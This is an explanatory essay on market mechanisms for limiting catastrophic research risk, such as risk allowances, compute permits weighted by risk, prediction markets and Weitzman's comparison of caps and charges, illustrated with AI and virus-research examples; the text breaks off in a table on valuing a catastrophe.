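# Tradable allowances and market-priced risk estimates for research on transformative technologies

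## What a market in research risk is meant to do

A market in research risk is meant to put a price on the chance that a research project ends in catastrophe, and to limit how much of that risk researchers may impose on everyone else. The idea borrows from carbon markets, in which firms trade rights to pollute under a fixed total, and from prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the odds serve as a forecast. Nobody has built a market in research risk, and the small literature of proposals ranges from internet forum posts to formal economic models. *LLM Harms* (2025), a taxonomy of the damage that language models can do, lists cap-and-trade for computing power among the ideas that need pilot projects before their feasibility can be judged.

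### A project whose harm falls on outsiders

A company that builds the most capable AI models might use them to do the research that produces their successors. According to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of such companies wrote in a July 2026 letter that the full automation of AI research was close and would pose serious risks. The company's owners and staff would collect a good part of the gain if the project went well, but everyone alive would bear the loss if people permanently lost control of the systems. A company of 5,000 people makes up less than one millionth of the world's population, so nearly all of the possible harm would fall on people who had no say in the project.

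Economists call such a cost an externality. It falls on people who have no part in the decision, so whoever decides has no financial reason to count it. Suppose the project would earn the company $2 billion but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The expected harm (probability times size) is $10 billion, five times the gain. The company still goes ahead, because almost none of the $10 billion appears in its accounts.

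Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, models the same omission. Firms in his model choose between two new technologies, A and B, either of which may turn out to harm outsiders. Without regulation, the share of the economy that adopts A equals A's quality divided by the sum of the two qualities, regardless of the probability or size of the harm. Gans also recalls the chemist Thomas Midgley, who developed both freon and leaded petrol. Governments forced a switch away from each once the damage was clear. A market in research risk is meant for harms that may leave nobody able to switch by the time the damage is clear.

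The harm also falls on those who create the risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, separate catastrophes that people impose mostly on others, such as deepwater oil spills, from "commons catastrophes", which a group brings on itself. AI research has features of both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race in which ruin strikes both racers. Each racer counts only its own loss, while a planner who cares about both counts the two losses together. Each racer would therefore ignore half of the damage even if nobody else were harmed.

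A tax on excess profits would not close this gap. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that such levies apply to profits in general and so do not price any particular harm at the margin. A company that made its project twice as safe but earned the same profit would owe the same tax. To change what the company does, the price has to depend on the risk itself, which means someone has to estimate how large the risk is.

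### Five laboratories and one risk

Even competent, well-informed people disagree about how risky such research is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from over 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control. The rest put the chance lower. When any one of several groups can go ahead alone, such disagreement does damage even if none of them is selfish.

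Suppose five laboratories could each run the same experiment, making a flu virus more transmissible in order to study it. The knowledge is worth $200 million to the public. An escape that started a pandemic would cost $100 billion, and the true chance of one is 0.3 percent. The expected harm is therefore $300 million, more than the knowledge is worth, so nobody should run the experiment. None of the laboratories knows the true chance, and their honest estimates scatter randomly around it.

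| Laboratory | Its estimate of the risk | Expected harm, as it sees it | Net value, as it sees it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15% | $150 million | +$50 million | Goes ahead |
| B | 0.25% | $250 million | −$50 million | Declines |
| C | 0.30% | $300 million | −$100 million | Declines |
| D | 0.35% | $350 million | −$150 million | Declines |
| E | 0.45% | $450 million | −$250 million | Declines |

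The average of the five estimates is exactly right, and four of the five laboratories correctly decide not to run the experiment. Laboratory A runs it anyway, because it does not need the others' agreement.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, an initiative has a true value V, which nobody observes. Each of N agents is unbiased and wants only the common good. Each sees V plus a random error, and acts if the result is above zero. F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. When V is negative, a single agent wrongly goes ahead with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of the N does so with probability 1 − F(−V)<sup>N</sup>. If the errors follow a normal distribution and V lies one standard deviation below zero, a lone agent makes the mistake about 16 percent of the time.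 The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 percent with four agents, 58 percent with five, and 97 percent with twenty.

The unilateralist's curse resembles an older idea in auction theory, the winner's curse. When bidders for an oil field each estimate what it holds, the one with the highest estimate wins. That estimate is probably too high, so the winner overpays. Experienced bidders protect themselves by bidding less, based on what the field would be worth given that everyone else's estimate was lower. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to laboratories, arguing that each should ask what its project is worth given that all the others have declined it. In one version of their model, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, or one standard deviation when there are four. This advice is sound, but following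 it requires each laboratory to know roughly how many others could do the same thing and how far their estimates tend to stray, and then to hold itself back.

The release of wild rabbits in Australia is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Many people in the nineteenth century could have released them, and it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, to do it in 1859. Among current technologies, Bostrom and colleagues mention gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a whole wild population. Scientists disagree about them. The opposite problem arises when any one party can block a good project, because the most pessimistic party then decides and too little happens. A market that gave every trader or assessor a veto would have this problem.

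*Strategic Preemption* uses the same name for something different. In the race it describes, a player who fears catastrophe and trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has the strongest reason to get there first. Because this problem comes from rivalry, better estimates of the risk would not necessarily solve it, but a limit that bound both players might.

The externality and the curse are separate failures, so fixing one does not fix the other. Suppose a law let laboratory A keep the whole $200 million benefit but made it pay for all the damage of a pandemic. (A could not actually pay $100 billion, which is a separate problem.) That would remove the externality. But A believes the risk is 0.15 percent, so it would expect to pay $150 million and would still go ahead. A fee based on the average of the five estimates would be $300 million, and A would stop. This is the argument for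 a price that no single optimist can set. It assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same mistaken paper, their average would be wrong too.

A laboratory can pay such a fee without changing its own estimate of the risk. In the working version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) recommend deferring to institutions that lift the curse, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". They had laws and customs in mind, but a market would be another such institution. Laboratory A could still believe that the risk is 0.15 percent while paying for 0.3 percent.

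### Cap-and-trade and prediction markets

Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions and lets trading set the price of emitting. It decides how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a group of factories may emit in a year and issues one allowance per tonne. The factories can buy and sell allowances during the year, and at the end each must hand in one for every tonne it emitted or pay a heavy penalty.

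Say an old plant and a new plant each emit 100 tonnes, the cap is 150 tonnes, and each plant receives 75 allowances. The new plant can cut its emissions for $20 a tonne, the old one for $60. If both cut 25 tonnes, the total cost is $2,000. If the new plant instead cuts 50 tonnes and sells its 25 spare allowances to the old one, the total cost is $1,000, and both plants are better off at any allowance price between $20 and $60. The government has to set the cap, but it doesn't need to know either plant's costs.

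*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) explains that the cap holds because companies may trade allowances but nobody can create new ones. The cap can still be set at the wrong level. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) recounts how the European Union launched its carbon market in 2005 with too many permits, saw the price crash, and then tightened the cap. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47 percent, though other causes may account for part of that.

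In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, for instance "this laboratory reports an accidental infection before the end of the year". Suppose the contract trades at 7 cents. Someone who thinks the chance is 10 percent will buy, since she pays 7 cents for something worth 10 cents to her, and her buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 4 percent will sell, which pushes the price down. The price settles when neither side wants to bet more, and a price of 7 cents can then be read as a probability of roughly 7 percent. People who are often wrong lose money to people who are often right, so everyone has a reason to study the risk more carefully or stay out of the market. Laboratory A could trade on its optimism, but it would be one of many traders.

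A market in research risk would combine tradable allowances with market-priced risk estimates. For example, a regulator might issue 1,000 allowances for the year, each covering a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, for a total of about one in a thousand. If traders, or some other source, put the chance that a given project causes a catastrophe at 200 in a million, the project would need 200 allowances. At $1 million each, the researchers would have to pay $200 million or make the project safer so that it needs fewer.

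The price of a prediction contract is easy to confuse with the price of an allowance. The first is the probability that a factual claim is true. The second is the cost of using part of a limited total, which depends on how many projects researchers want to carry out and how much money they expect to make from them. Allowances could become very expensive in a year when every project was fairly safe, because there were a great many projects.

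### Finding out the risk and limiting it

The market is meant to estimate how risky each project is and to limit the total risk from all projects. A design can do either without the other, as most existing proposals do.

A prediction market on its own limits nothing. A company can read that traders put its project at 7 percent and carry on. Plenty of rules, on the other hand, limit AI development with no market in sight. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, includes a cap on how capable a model companies may use to automate their research. Another of the group's options, which Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes as a starting point, would allow each company at most a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month. Outside assessors would judge whether a company was under the limit. Gan builds a formal model around such a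 ceiling, in which a laboratory that reaches it slows down and moves computing power into safety research. Nobody in the model buys or sells the right to impose risk. (A steady 1 percent a month, incidentally, comes to about 11 percent over a year.)

A trading scheme does not necessarily include an estimate of catastrophic risk either. Bornstein and Bedi propose a working cap-and-trade scheme for AI, but their allowances cover computation, and they aim to lower emissions and give small companies and academics a fairer chance. Christoph comes closer to combining trading with risk estimates, proposing tradable permits that each cover more computing power for developers whom independent evaluators judge to be safer. The evaluators would decide what counts as risky, and traders would set only the price of a permit.

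*Risk contracts a crackpot idea to save the world*, a 2016 forum post and the oldest of these proposals, suggests tradable rights to endanger humanity, modeled on carbon permits. It contains almost nothing about estimating the risk. One reader mistook it for a betting scheme and offered a wager that humanity would still be around in ten years. When the author replied that the idea was quite different from betting on extinction, the reader agreed and asked how anyone would then measure the risk. Elsewhere in the thread, the author wrote that reasonably certain upper bounds would be enough, as in rocket design, but other readers doubted that anyone could find such bounds for an unprecedented event.

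That question matters because a cap limits only the assessed risk, the figure officially assigned to each project. If the assessments are ten times too low, a cap of one in a thousand allows an actual risk of one in a hundred, even though every project holds the right number of allowances. A more accurate market does not settle the size of the cap, though. The Tony Blair Institute's *Prediction worth testing betting markets would improve our governing institutions* proposes choosing goals democratically and using prediction markets to help reach them. The same division fits here, since a bet cannot resolve how much risk a society should accept.

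### What "decentralised" can mean

Proposals in this area often go by the name "decentralised", and the word covers at least three arrangements.

In the mildest sense, a market is decentralised if many traders set the price. The European carbon market is decentralised in this sense, although a public authority issues every allowance and punishes anyone who surrenders too few.

Private parties might also handle enforcement. *Extinction Bounties*, an online proposal, would let anyone earn a reward for finding dangerous research. Very large fines would fund the rewards, and insurers would guarantee payment so that offenders could not escape the fines through bankruptcy. The state would have less policing to do, but legislators would still have to pass a law imposing the fines.

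The most ambitious version has no central operator. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) trace prediction markets that avoid full reliance on a central intermediary back to 2011 and count hundreds of proposals. For allowances, the clearest attempt is the 2016 forum post. Everyone alive would start with a personal budget of 10<sup>−15</sup>, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of destroying the world, and could sell it. A seller would have to deduct something from their own budget for the risk that the buyer broke the terms, and could not sell at all if that risk exceeded what remained in the budget.

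With a little over seven billion people in 2016, those budgets add up to about seven chances in a million. When a commenter asked where the figure of 10<sup>−15</sup> came from, the author answered that "we" would choose it arbitrarily. Trading can work without a central authority, and perhaps policing can too, but somebody has to set the total. The allowances have value only if the people who might run dangerous projects accept that total or have no choice.

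## Choosing what one allowance permits

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but research risk has no such natural unit. The most direct choice is for each allowance to permit a small probability of catastrophe, as in the earlier example of 1,000 allowances worth one in a million each. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so some designers would ration something they can count, such as a project's computing power or the number of projects.

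| One allowance permits | What someone must measure | How closely it tracks harm | How a researcher could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe | The probability that each project ends in catastrophe | Exactly, if the estimates are right | Mislead whoever makes the estimate |
| A quantity of computing power | Operations performed, from data-center records | Loosely, and differently each year as algorithms improve | Split a run into pieces, or move work to a stage that the rules ignore |
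| One project | The number of projects, under an agreed definition | Only as well as projects resemble one another | Merge several experiments into one large project |

### A probability of catastrophe

The forum post *Risk Contracts* sets out rules for a personal risk budget. In its sample contract, the holder starts with a budget of a five-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world and promises never to let the balance fall below zero. For every action, the holder subtracts the probability that it destroys the world. Closely correlated actions count as one. Breaking the contract counts as heavily as destroying the world, so an action with a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a breach uses a fifth of the starting budget.

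If all of the roughly 7.4 billion people alive in 2016 held such a budget, the total permitted risk would be nearly 4 percent. That is 5,000 times what the author's other figure, 10<sup>−15</sup> per person, would allow. A project with a risk of 200 in a million would have to buy the entire budgets of 40 million people.

The rule that sellers must cover the risk of the buyer cheating makes such purchases almost impossible. Suppose a woman with an allowance of 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> wants to sell 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> to a laboratory and sees a one-in-a-trillion chance that it will cheat. She deducts 10<sup>−12</sup> for that risk, transfers 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup> and keeps the remaining 2 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. But to sell any of her allowance, she must be more than 99.9999999995 percent sure that the laboratory will keep its word, and nobody can be that sure of a stranger.

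The author considered AI a special case because whoever builds an AI system has some control over how reliably it keeps the contract. An AI that builds a successor would pass on part of its budget under the same rules. If each unit of safety work halves the chance of the successor going wrong, and each successor gets half of its parent's budget, every generation needs one more unit of work than the one before. Ten generations take 55 units and twenty take 210, so the total grows roughly with the square of the number of generations.

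One commenter doubted that anyone could measure the risks. Carbon emissions are easy to measure, and each emitter is small enough that its effect rises in proportion to what it emits. Measuring a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying the world seemed far harder, especially where the danger comes from conflict, since a threat might make war more or less likely. The author thought upper bounds would be enough and replied that a designer could keep adding error-checking modules until the bound fell within the risk budget.

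Another commenter brought up Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk. Pricing the risks in a model may lead people to take fewer of those risks and more of the ones it leaves out. An allowance market could encourage this even if everyone is honest, because a laboratory would owe fewer allowances if it replaced a well-understood danger with a new one that its assessor's method missed.

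Such extreme precision is needed because the total is divided among billions of people. A regulator that issued a thousand one-in-a-million allowances would only have to distinguish a project with a risk of 50 in a million from one with a risk of 200 in a million. That is still very hard for an event that has never happened, but much easier than the task the commenter objected to.

### When small risks add up

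Subtracting each risk from a budget assumes that risks add, but the same commenter pointed out that they don't quite. In Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, each pull carries a one-in-six chance of death if the player spins the cylinder every time. Seven pulls would use up 117 percent of a budget, but the player's chance of dying is only 72 percent. The player could also reduce the charge to 72 percent by calling the seven pulls one event, without changing the danger.

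For independent risks p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)…, which is always a little less than the sum. The author correctly answered that the difference is negligible when the probabilities are small. For example, the risks of a thousand independent projects at one in a million each add up to 1 in 1,000, and the exact chance is 0.9995 in 1,000.

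Allowances can also be measured in an exact unit. Horan and Lupi (2005), in *Tradeable risk permits to prevent future introductions of invasive alien species*, studied permits for ships whose ballast water might carry foreign species into the Great Lakes. Any ship might bring one in, but most do not, and inspectors cannot see which ones do. Feng and Hennessy (2008), in *Least-cost tradeable risk permit scheme for controlling risk*, pointed out that if the risks are independent, permits should be based on the logarithm of each ship's chance of causing no invasion. A project with risk p would owe −ln(1 − p) units. One pull of the trigger would require 0.182 units and seven would require 1.276, which converts back to the correct combined risk of 72 percent, and relabeling the pulls as one event would not reduce the total.

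Correlation causes larger errors. Suppose ten companies each run a 1 percent risk and all rely on the same safety method. If their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.6 percent. If the method either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance is only 1 percent. The sum is 10 percent in both cases. Adding is a cautious way to enforce a cap, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can never exceed the sum of the individual chances. But when the method works or fails for everyone, adding overcharges the tenth company, which doesn't raise the chance of a catastrophe at all.

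The sum can be too low when projects make one another more dangerous but the assessor looks at each in isolation. One laboratory might publish a tool for designing viruses, and another might sell a machine that makes them to order. If each alone carries a risk of one in a million, the two projects together need only two allowances, even if the combination carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. Rivalry can have the same effect if each company cuts its safety testing because the others are close behind. To correct for this, the assessor would have to estimate how much risk each project adds to everything already under way, and the number of allowances each project needed would then depend on who applied first.

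The commenter also objected that a budget of this kind should replenish. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying, but by Saturday the risk is over and the person's future is intact. If the trip was worth the risk once, it may be worth it again. The author disagreed, because in his scheme the budget records what share of all possible futures the holder has spoiled, and surviving does not restore them. He also argued that people cannot each be left to weigh risks against benefits. If everyone thought a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the world was an acceptable risk for a huge personal gain, a thousand such gambles would have a 63 percent chance of destroying it.

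A lifetime budget limits the total chance of catastrophe over the whole period, as seen from the start. Yearly allowances renew each January, and the monthly risk ceiling described earlier renews each month, so risk accumulates under both. A cap of 1 in 1,000 a year allows a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe over a century. Anyone who wants to limit the risk over a century has to account for this accumulation when setting the yearly cap.

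### Earlier permits for everyday risks

Economists and lawyers proposed trading in risk long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Huber (1984), in *The Market for Risk*, wanted to let producers of the same physical hazard trade their safety duties. In his main example, radiation, most of the public's exposure came from X-ray machines. Reducing that exposure cost $3,600 per life saved, compared with about $1 billion per life for better disposal of civilian nuclear waste. Under his proposal, a nuclear plant could vent a little more gas if it paid local dentists to upgrade their machines. Huber also suggested that the safety duty should grow slightly with each trade, so that the public got part of the saving.

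Opponents of such trading feared "hot spots", in which one group bears most of the risk. Huber thought this fear exaggerated, and the problem hardly arises for a catastrophe that would kill people everywhere, since everyone faces the same chance of it wherever the project takes place. His requirement that the hazards be physically alike is harder to apply to transformative technologies. Radiation has the same effect on the body whether it comes from a dentist's machine or a reactor, but an escaped virus and an AI system that nobody can shut down have little in common except that either might cause a catastrophe. Trading between them therefore needs a more abstract unit.

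Söllner (1999), in *Environmental Health Risks and Tradable Health Risk Permits*, proposed such a unit. Firms would need permits for the statistical deaths their pollution causes. For example, a pollutant that raises the risk of death by two in a million for five million people causes ten statistical deaths. Söllner thought the permits would require a clear decision about how many deaths are acceptable and then achieve that number efficiently. He conceded that the formula linking emissions to health would have to be a simplification, and that the permits would need other regulation alongside them.

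Measuring risk in statistical deaths would also account for the size of a catastrophe, whereas the plain probability unit counts every catastrophe as equally bad. A one-in-a-million chance of killing ten million people is 10 statistical deaths, while the same chance of killing all eight billion people is 8,000.

Dean (1995), in *Marketable risk permits for natural disaster mitigation*, proposed a way to trade risk while measuring very little. A building code would set two levels of safety, and each new building would come with some permits. A developer who built to the lower level would have to buy more permits, while one who built to the higher level could sell some. An inspector would only need to check which level a building met. Dean expected the scheme to help good safety rules pass. Developers with unusually high costs normally fight hardest against a stricter code and often defeat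 it, but under this scheme they could buy permits instead of building to the higher level. A regulator could do the same with two standards of laboratory containment, though every laboratory at the same level would then need the same number of permits, however dangerous its experiments were.

Space agencies went further than any of these proposals by running a shared budget of probability, though without trading. In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance that exploration would contaminate a planet with microbes from Earth. According to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), the United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 in 10,000, and all other countries together received 1.2 in 10,000. A NASA official divided the American share among missions, taking into account how many similar missions were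 likely to follow. The two Viking missions to Mars started with 0.72 in 10,000 each, and NASA raised their combined share from 1.44 to 2 in 10,000 after the earlier Mariner missions succeeded. This is roughly the replenishment that the commenter on *Risk Contracts* had in mind.

The budget failed because the risk estimates were too uncertain. To find a mission's risk, analysts multiplied the number of microbes on board by the chances that a microbe would survive sterilization and the flight, reach the surface, escape from the spacecraft and grow. NASA's estimates of the number of microbes on a Viking-type landing capsule ranged from 100,000 to 1 billion. According to the National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, estimates of the chance of growth varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978.

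In 1984 COSPAR replaced the calculation with mission categories. Later rules let a Mars lander without life-detection instruments carry up to 300,000 spores on its surfaces. Engineers can check a spore count, but the National Academies observe that choosing a level of cleanliness still implies an assumption about the chance of growth. A limit on computing power likewise implies an assumption about how dangerous each unit is.

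### Computing power, weighted by risk

Christoph's proposal for AI starts from what data centers already record. Cloud providers log computing power by the hour for each chip, because they bill for it. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using their computing power and other signs of capability, and cap the total computing power for those runs over a period. Developers would obtain permits denominated in computing power. Independent evaluations would inform a risk multiplier for each developer, lower for strong safeguards and little potential for misuse. Developers could trade permits, and random audits would check that they held enough. In its simplest form, the obligation is:

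permits owed = computing power × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no figures, but an example of two developers with equal training runs shows how it would work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs now probably exceed 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. If one permit covers 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and costs $1 million, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs 100 permits before weighting.

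| Developer | Unweighted permits | Risk multiplier | Permits owed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | $80 million |
| Weak safeguards | 100 | 1.5 | 150 | $150 million |

The developer with weak safeguards pays $70 million more for the same run. Lowering its multiplier to 1.0 would save it $50 million, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on security and testing. The cap applies to weighted computing power, so the actual computing power used can grow as developers become safer. The 230 permits in the table cover two runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but would cover nearly three if both developers had a multiplier of 0.8.

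The accuracy of this way of pricing catastrophe depends almost entirely on the multipliers. In the example, the developer with weak safeguards pays not quite twice as much, which is far too little if its run is fifty times as likely to end in disaster. For the price to match the danger, the multiplier would have to be proportional to the probability of catastrophe per unit of computing power. Multiplying that by the computing power gives the probability of catastrophe, so a perfect multiplier would turn the permits into probability allowances. Christoph's version is appealing in practice because evaluators could begin with a rough ranking of developers and still give each one a reason to improve.

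Christoph concedes that computing power is not the same as harm and that permits would have to work alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular uses. He also expects trouble with defining high-stakes runs, with developers who split their work to stay below the threshold, and with governments that might use the monitoring to spy on private research. He answers that banks already hold capital in proportion to the riskiness of their assets, under rules with similar weaknesses, and that imperfect pricing is better than none. This argument is fair where the alternative is no regulation, but weaker if a developer can use a cheap permit to justify a run that the government would otherwise have stopped.

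*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that computing power is a very imperfect proxy for risk, less closely tied to risk than a model's capabilities are, and should not directly determine whether a risk is acceptable. The paper approves of using computing power to pick out models that need closer examination, as the EU's AI Act does. Christoph would also use it to determine how much each developer owes.

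It also matters which computing power counts toward a permit. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large initial training run, because regulators could not practically remeasure a model after every later adjustment. It acknowledges that these adjustments can make a model much more capable, so a developer could need fewer permits by moving effort into them. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper adds that powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and that their risks come partly from this software and from the computing power used to run them. The forum proposal *Risk Tokens* instead starts from inference, the running of a finished model, and would classify it by risk.

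### Algorithms that need less computing power

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted next year will do about as much damage as one emitted today, but a unit of computing power becomes more dangerous over time because better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about six, but its results for three families of models range from one to fifty. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from three to sixty.

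The table shows how many unweighted permits a developer would need to reproduce the capability of a run that takes 100 permits today.

| Yearly fall in computing power needed | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Sixfold | 100 | 17 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Sixtyfold | 100 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

At the sixfold rate, a fixed cap would allow 216 times as many runs of the same capability after three years. To keep the number constant, the regulator would have to divide the cap by six or raise everyone's multiplier sixfold every year. If it assumed a threefold rate when the true rate was sixfold, the number of runs allowed would double each year.

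The pace of algorithmic progress may depend on the cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress may come from companies training at larger scale, rather than from a steady stream of new ideas. If so, a cap that kept training runs from growing would also slow the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so the capability each permit allows would change more slowly.

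If training needs less computing power, developers can also leave the market altogether. Barnett explains that a dangerous run may eventually fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, and that developers may learn to spread one run across many such clusters. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, limits on computing power would probably stop working. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research into better algorithms, which a permit for computing power does not cover. It matters all the more to stop developers from training a dangerous model because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few are enough to run the trained model.

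### A trading scheme for efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi also ration computing, but they want companies to use less of it for each task. They exclude training because they think capping it would be unrealistic and would harm research. Their allowances cover inference for consumers. A company's free allocation is A = O × B × C, where O is the number of operations it performs, B is a benchmark for the power each operation should need, and C is a factor that regulators can adjust. A company that needs less power per operation than the benchmark has allowances left over to sell. The allocation rises with a company's output, so the total is not fixed in advance as it is under an ordinary cap.

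In the paper's formal result, a company chooses how many operations, x, to perform. More operations reduce its model's errors, written as x<sup>−k</sup>, where k is a positive constant, but each operation costs a. The company does best when the reduction in errors from one more operation equals its cost, which happens at x = (k/a)<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>. With trading, each operation also uses up an allowance that the company could have sold for b. The cost of an operation rises to a + b, and the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))<sup>1/(k+1)</sup>. If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, the company goes from 10 operations to about 7.1, a cut of 29 percent.

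The number of allowances the company received affects how much it earns or pays, but only the price b changes its behavior, and the model takes b as given. A tax of b on each operation would have the same effect. The theorem therefore proves that companies compute less when computing costs more, but it does not show how much they would compute in total under a market.

The model also does not represent catastrophes. Two equally efficient companies with the same output and the same C get the same allowances, even if one of them has no safeguards. A company that trained a dangerous AI model and used it only to build the next one would need no allowances. The reward for efficiency could even work against a cap on risk, because techniques that let an AI model run on less computing power also make a dangerous one cheaper to run.

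### A number of projects

Counting projects doesn't require estimating probabilities or metering, and it would be fairly easy for the largest AI training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. *Taking control* (2023) would let only a single international body develop AI above a certain amount of computing power. National regulators would supervise an intermediate range, and smaller systems would stay outside the body's control. This would be a monopoly, so there would be nothing to trade.

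Issuing allowances per project could also cover research in which computing power is a poor guide to danger, such as experiments on viruses. But the regulator would have to define a project. A laboratory could combine ten experiments into a single program and need one allowance rather than ten. A threshold for computing power, by contrast, encourages developers to split their work up to stay below it.

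Trading would make the differences between projects matter more. Suppose a regulator issues ten allowances, expecting five small projects with a risk of 10 in a million each and five large ones with a risk of 500 in a million each. The total risk would be 2,550 in a million. If large projects are also more profitable, their owners will outbid the others for all ten allowances, and the total will rise to 5,000 in a million without anyone breaking a rule. The regulator could require a large project to hold fifty allowances instead of one, but setting that number would require the same risk estimates as a probability allowance.

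## Setting the total, and choosing between a cap and a charge

A regulator that has chosen a unit of risk still has to decide how much risk to allow. Under a cap, it issues a fixed number of allowances and trading sets the price. Under a charge, it fixes the price per unit, and the total depends on how the laboratories respond. Arthur Pigou introduced the charge in 1920, and tradable permits followed in 1968 (Weitzman, 2018, *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*). The choice between them can matter because laboratories know better than the regulator what it costs to make their research safer. If the regulator knew these costs exactly, every cap would have a matching charge that led to the same total.

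### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out whether a cap or a charge does better when the regulator has to guess the costs. Suppose unregulated laboratories would create a total risk of catastrophe of 1,500 in a million a year, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Each one-in-a-million unit of risk then carries $10 million of expected harm. The first unit costs $5 million to remove, and each further unit costs $10,000 more than the one before, so the 500th costs about $10 million. The regulator should aim to remove 500 units and leave 1,000. It can do this by issuing 1,000 allowances or by charging $10 million per unit.

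Now suppose safety work turns out to cost $1 million more per unit than the regulator expected. Under the cap, the laboratories still have to remove 500 units. The last hundred cost between $10 million and $11 million each but prevent only $10 million of harm each, which wastes $50 million in all. Under the charge, the laboratories stop after 400 units, the number the regulator would have chosen if it had known the true cost. If safety work instead turns out to cost $1 million less per unit than expected, the charge leads them to remove 600 units. The cap gives them no reason to go beyond 500, so it again does $50 million worse than the charge.

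Weitzman's general formula is:

advantage of a charge over a cap = σ² × (c − b) / 2c²

- σ² is the variance of the surprise in the cost of removing a unit of risk.
- c is the slope of the marginal cost of reducing risk: how much more each further unit costs to remove than the one before.
- b is the slope of marginal harm: how much more damage each further unit of risk does than the one before.

The formula follows from how laboratories respond to the surprise, θ. Under a charge, they remove θ/c fewer units of risk than under the cap, which avoids θ²/2c of wasteful spending. But if each further unit of risk does more harm than the one before, the extra risk does bθ²/2c² of additional damage. Subtracting the second amount from the first and averaging over possible surprises gives the formula. In the example, in millions of dollars, σ² is 1, c is 0.01 and b is 0, so the charge is better by $50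 million. If each further unit of risk did $30,000 more harm than the one before, b would be 0.03 and the cap would be better by $100 million.

Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula because it worsens the results of a cap and a charge equally, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

### Why a small probability favours a charge

If the size of a catastrophe stays the same, each additional unit of risk adds the same expected harm, so the slope b is zero. Pollution often works differently. In Weitzman's example, a river is just clean enough for swimming, and a little more pollution does far more damage than the same amount did before.

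Strictly, b is slightly below zero, because independent risks combine to slightly less than their sum. At a total of 1,000 in a million, one more unit adds about 0.1 percent less harm than the first. This slightly strengthens the case for a charge. With b at zero, the formula simplifies to σ²/2c, which is always positive. Weitzman wrote of such cases that "it would be foolish to name quantities". The regulator should instead set a price equal to the harm per unit.

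Economists who apply the formula to climate change reach a similar conclusion. The carbon dioxide emitted in five or ten years is a small fraction of what is already in the atmosphere, so the damage per tonne hardly changes over that time.

### Reasons to cap the risk all the same

To set a charge, the regulator needs a money value for the catastrophe, and people disagree on what it should be. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that US government agencies routinely value an average American life at $10 million or more. The charge depends enormously on whether the regulator uses that figure and whose lives it counts.

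| What the regulator counts | Value of the loss | Charge per one-in-a-million unit |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage of $10 trillion | $10 trillion | $10 million |
| The lives of 340 million Americans, at $10 million each | $3.4 quadrillion | $3.4 billion |
| The lives of 8 billion people, at $10 million each | $80 quadrillion | $80 billion |

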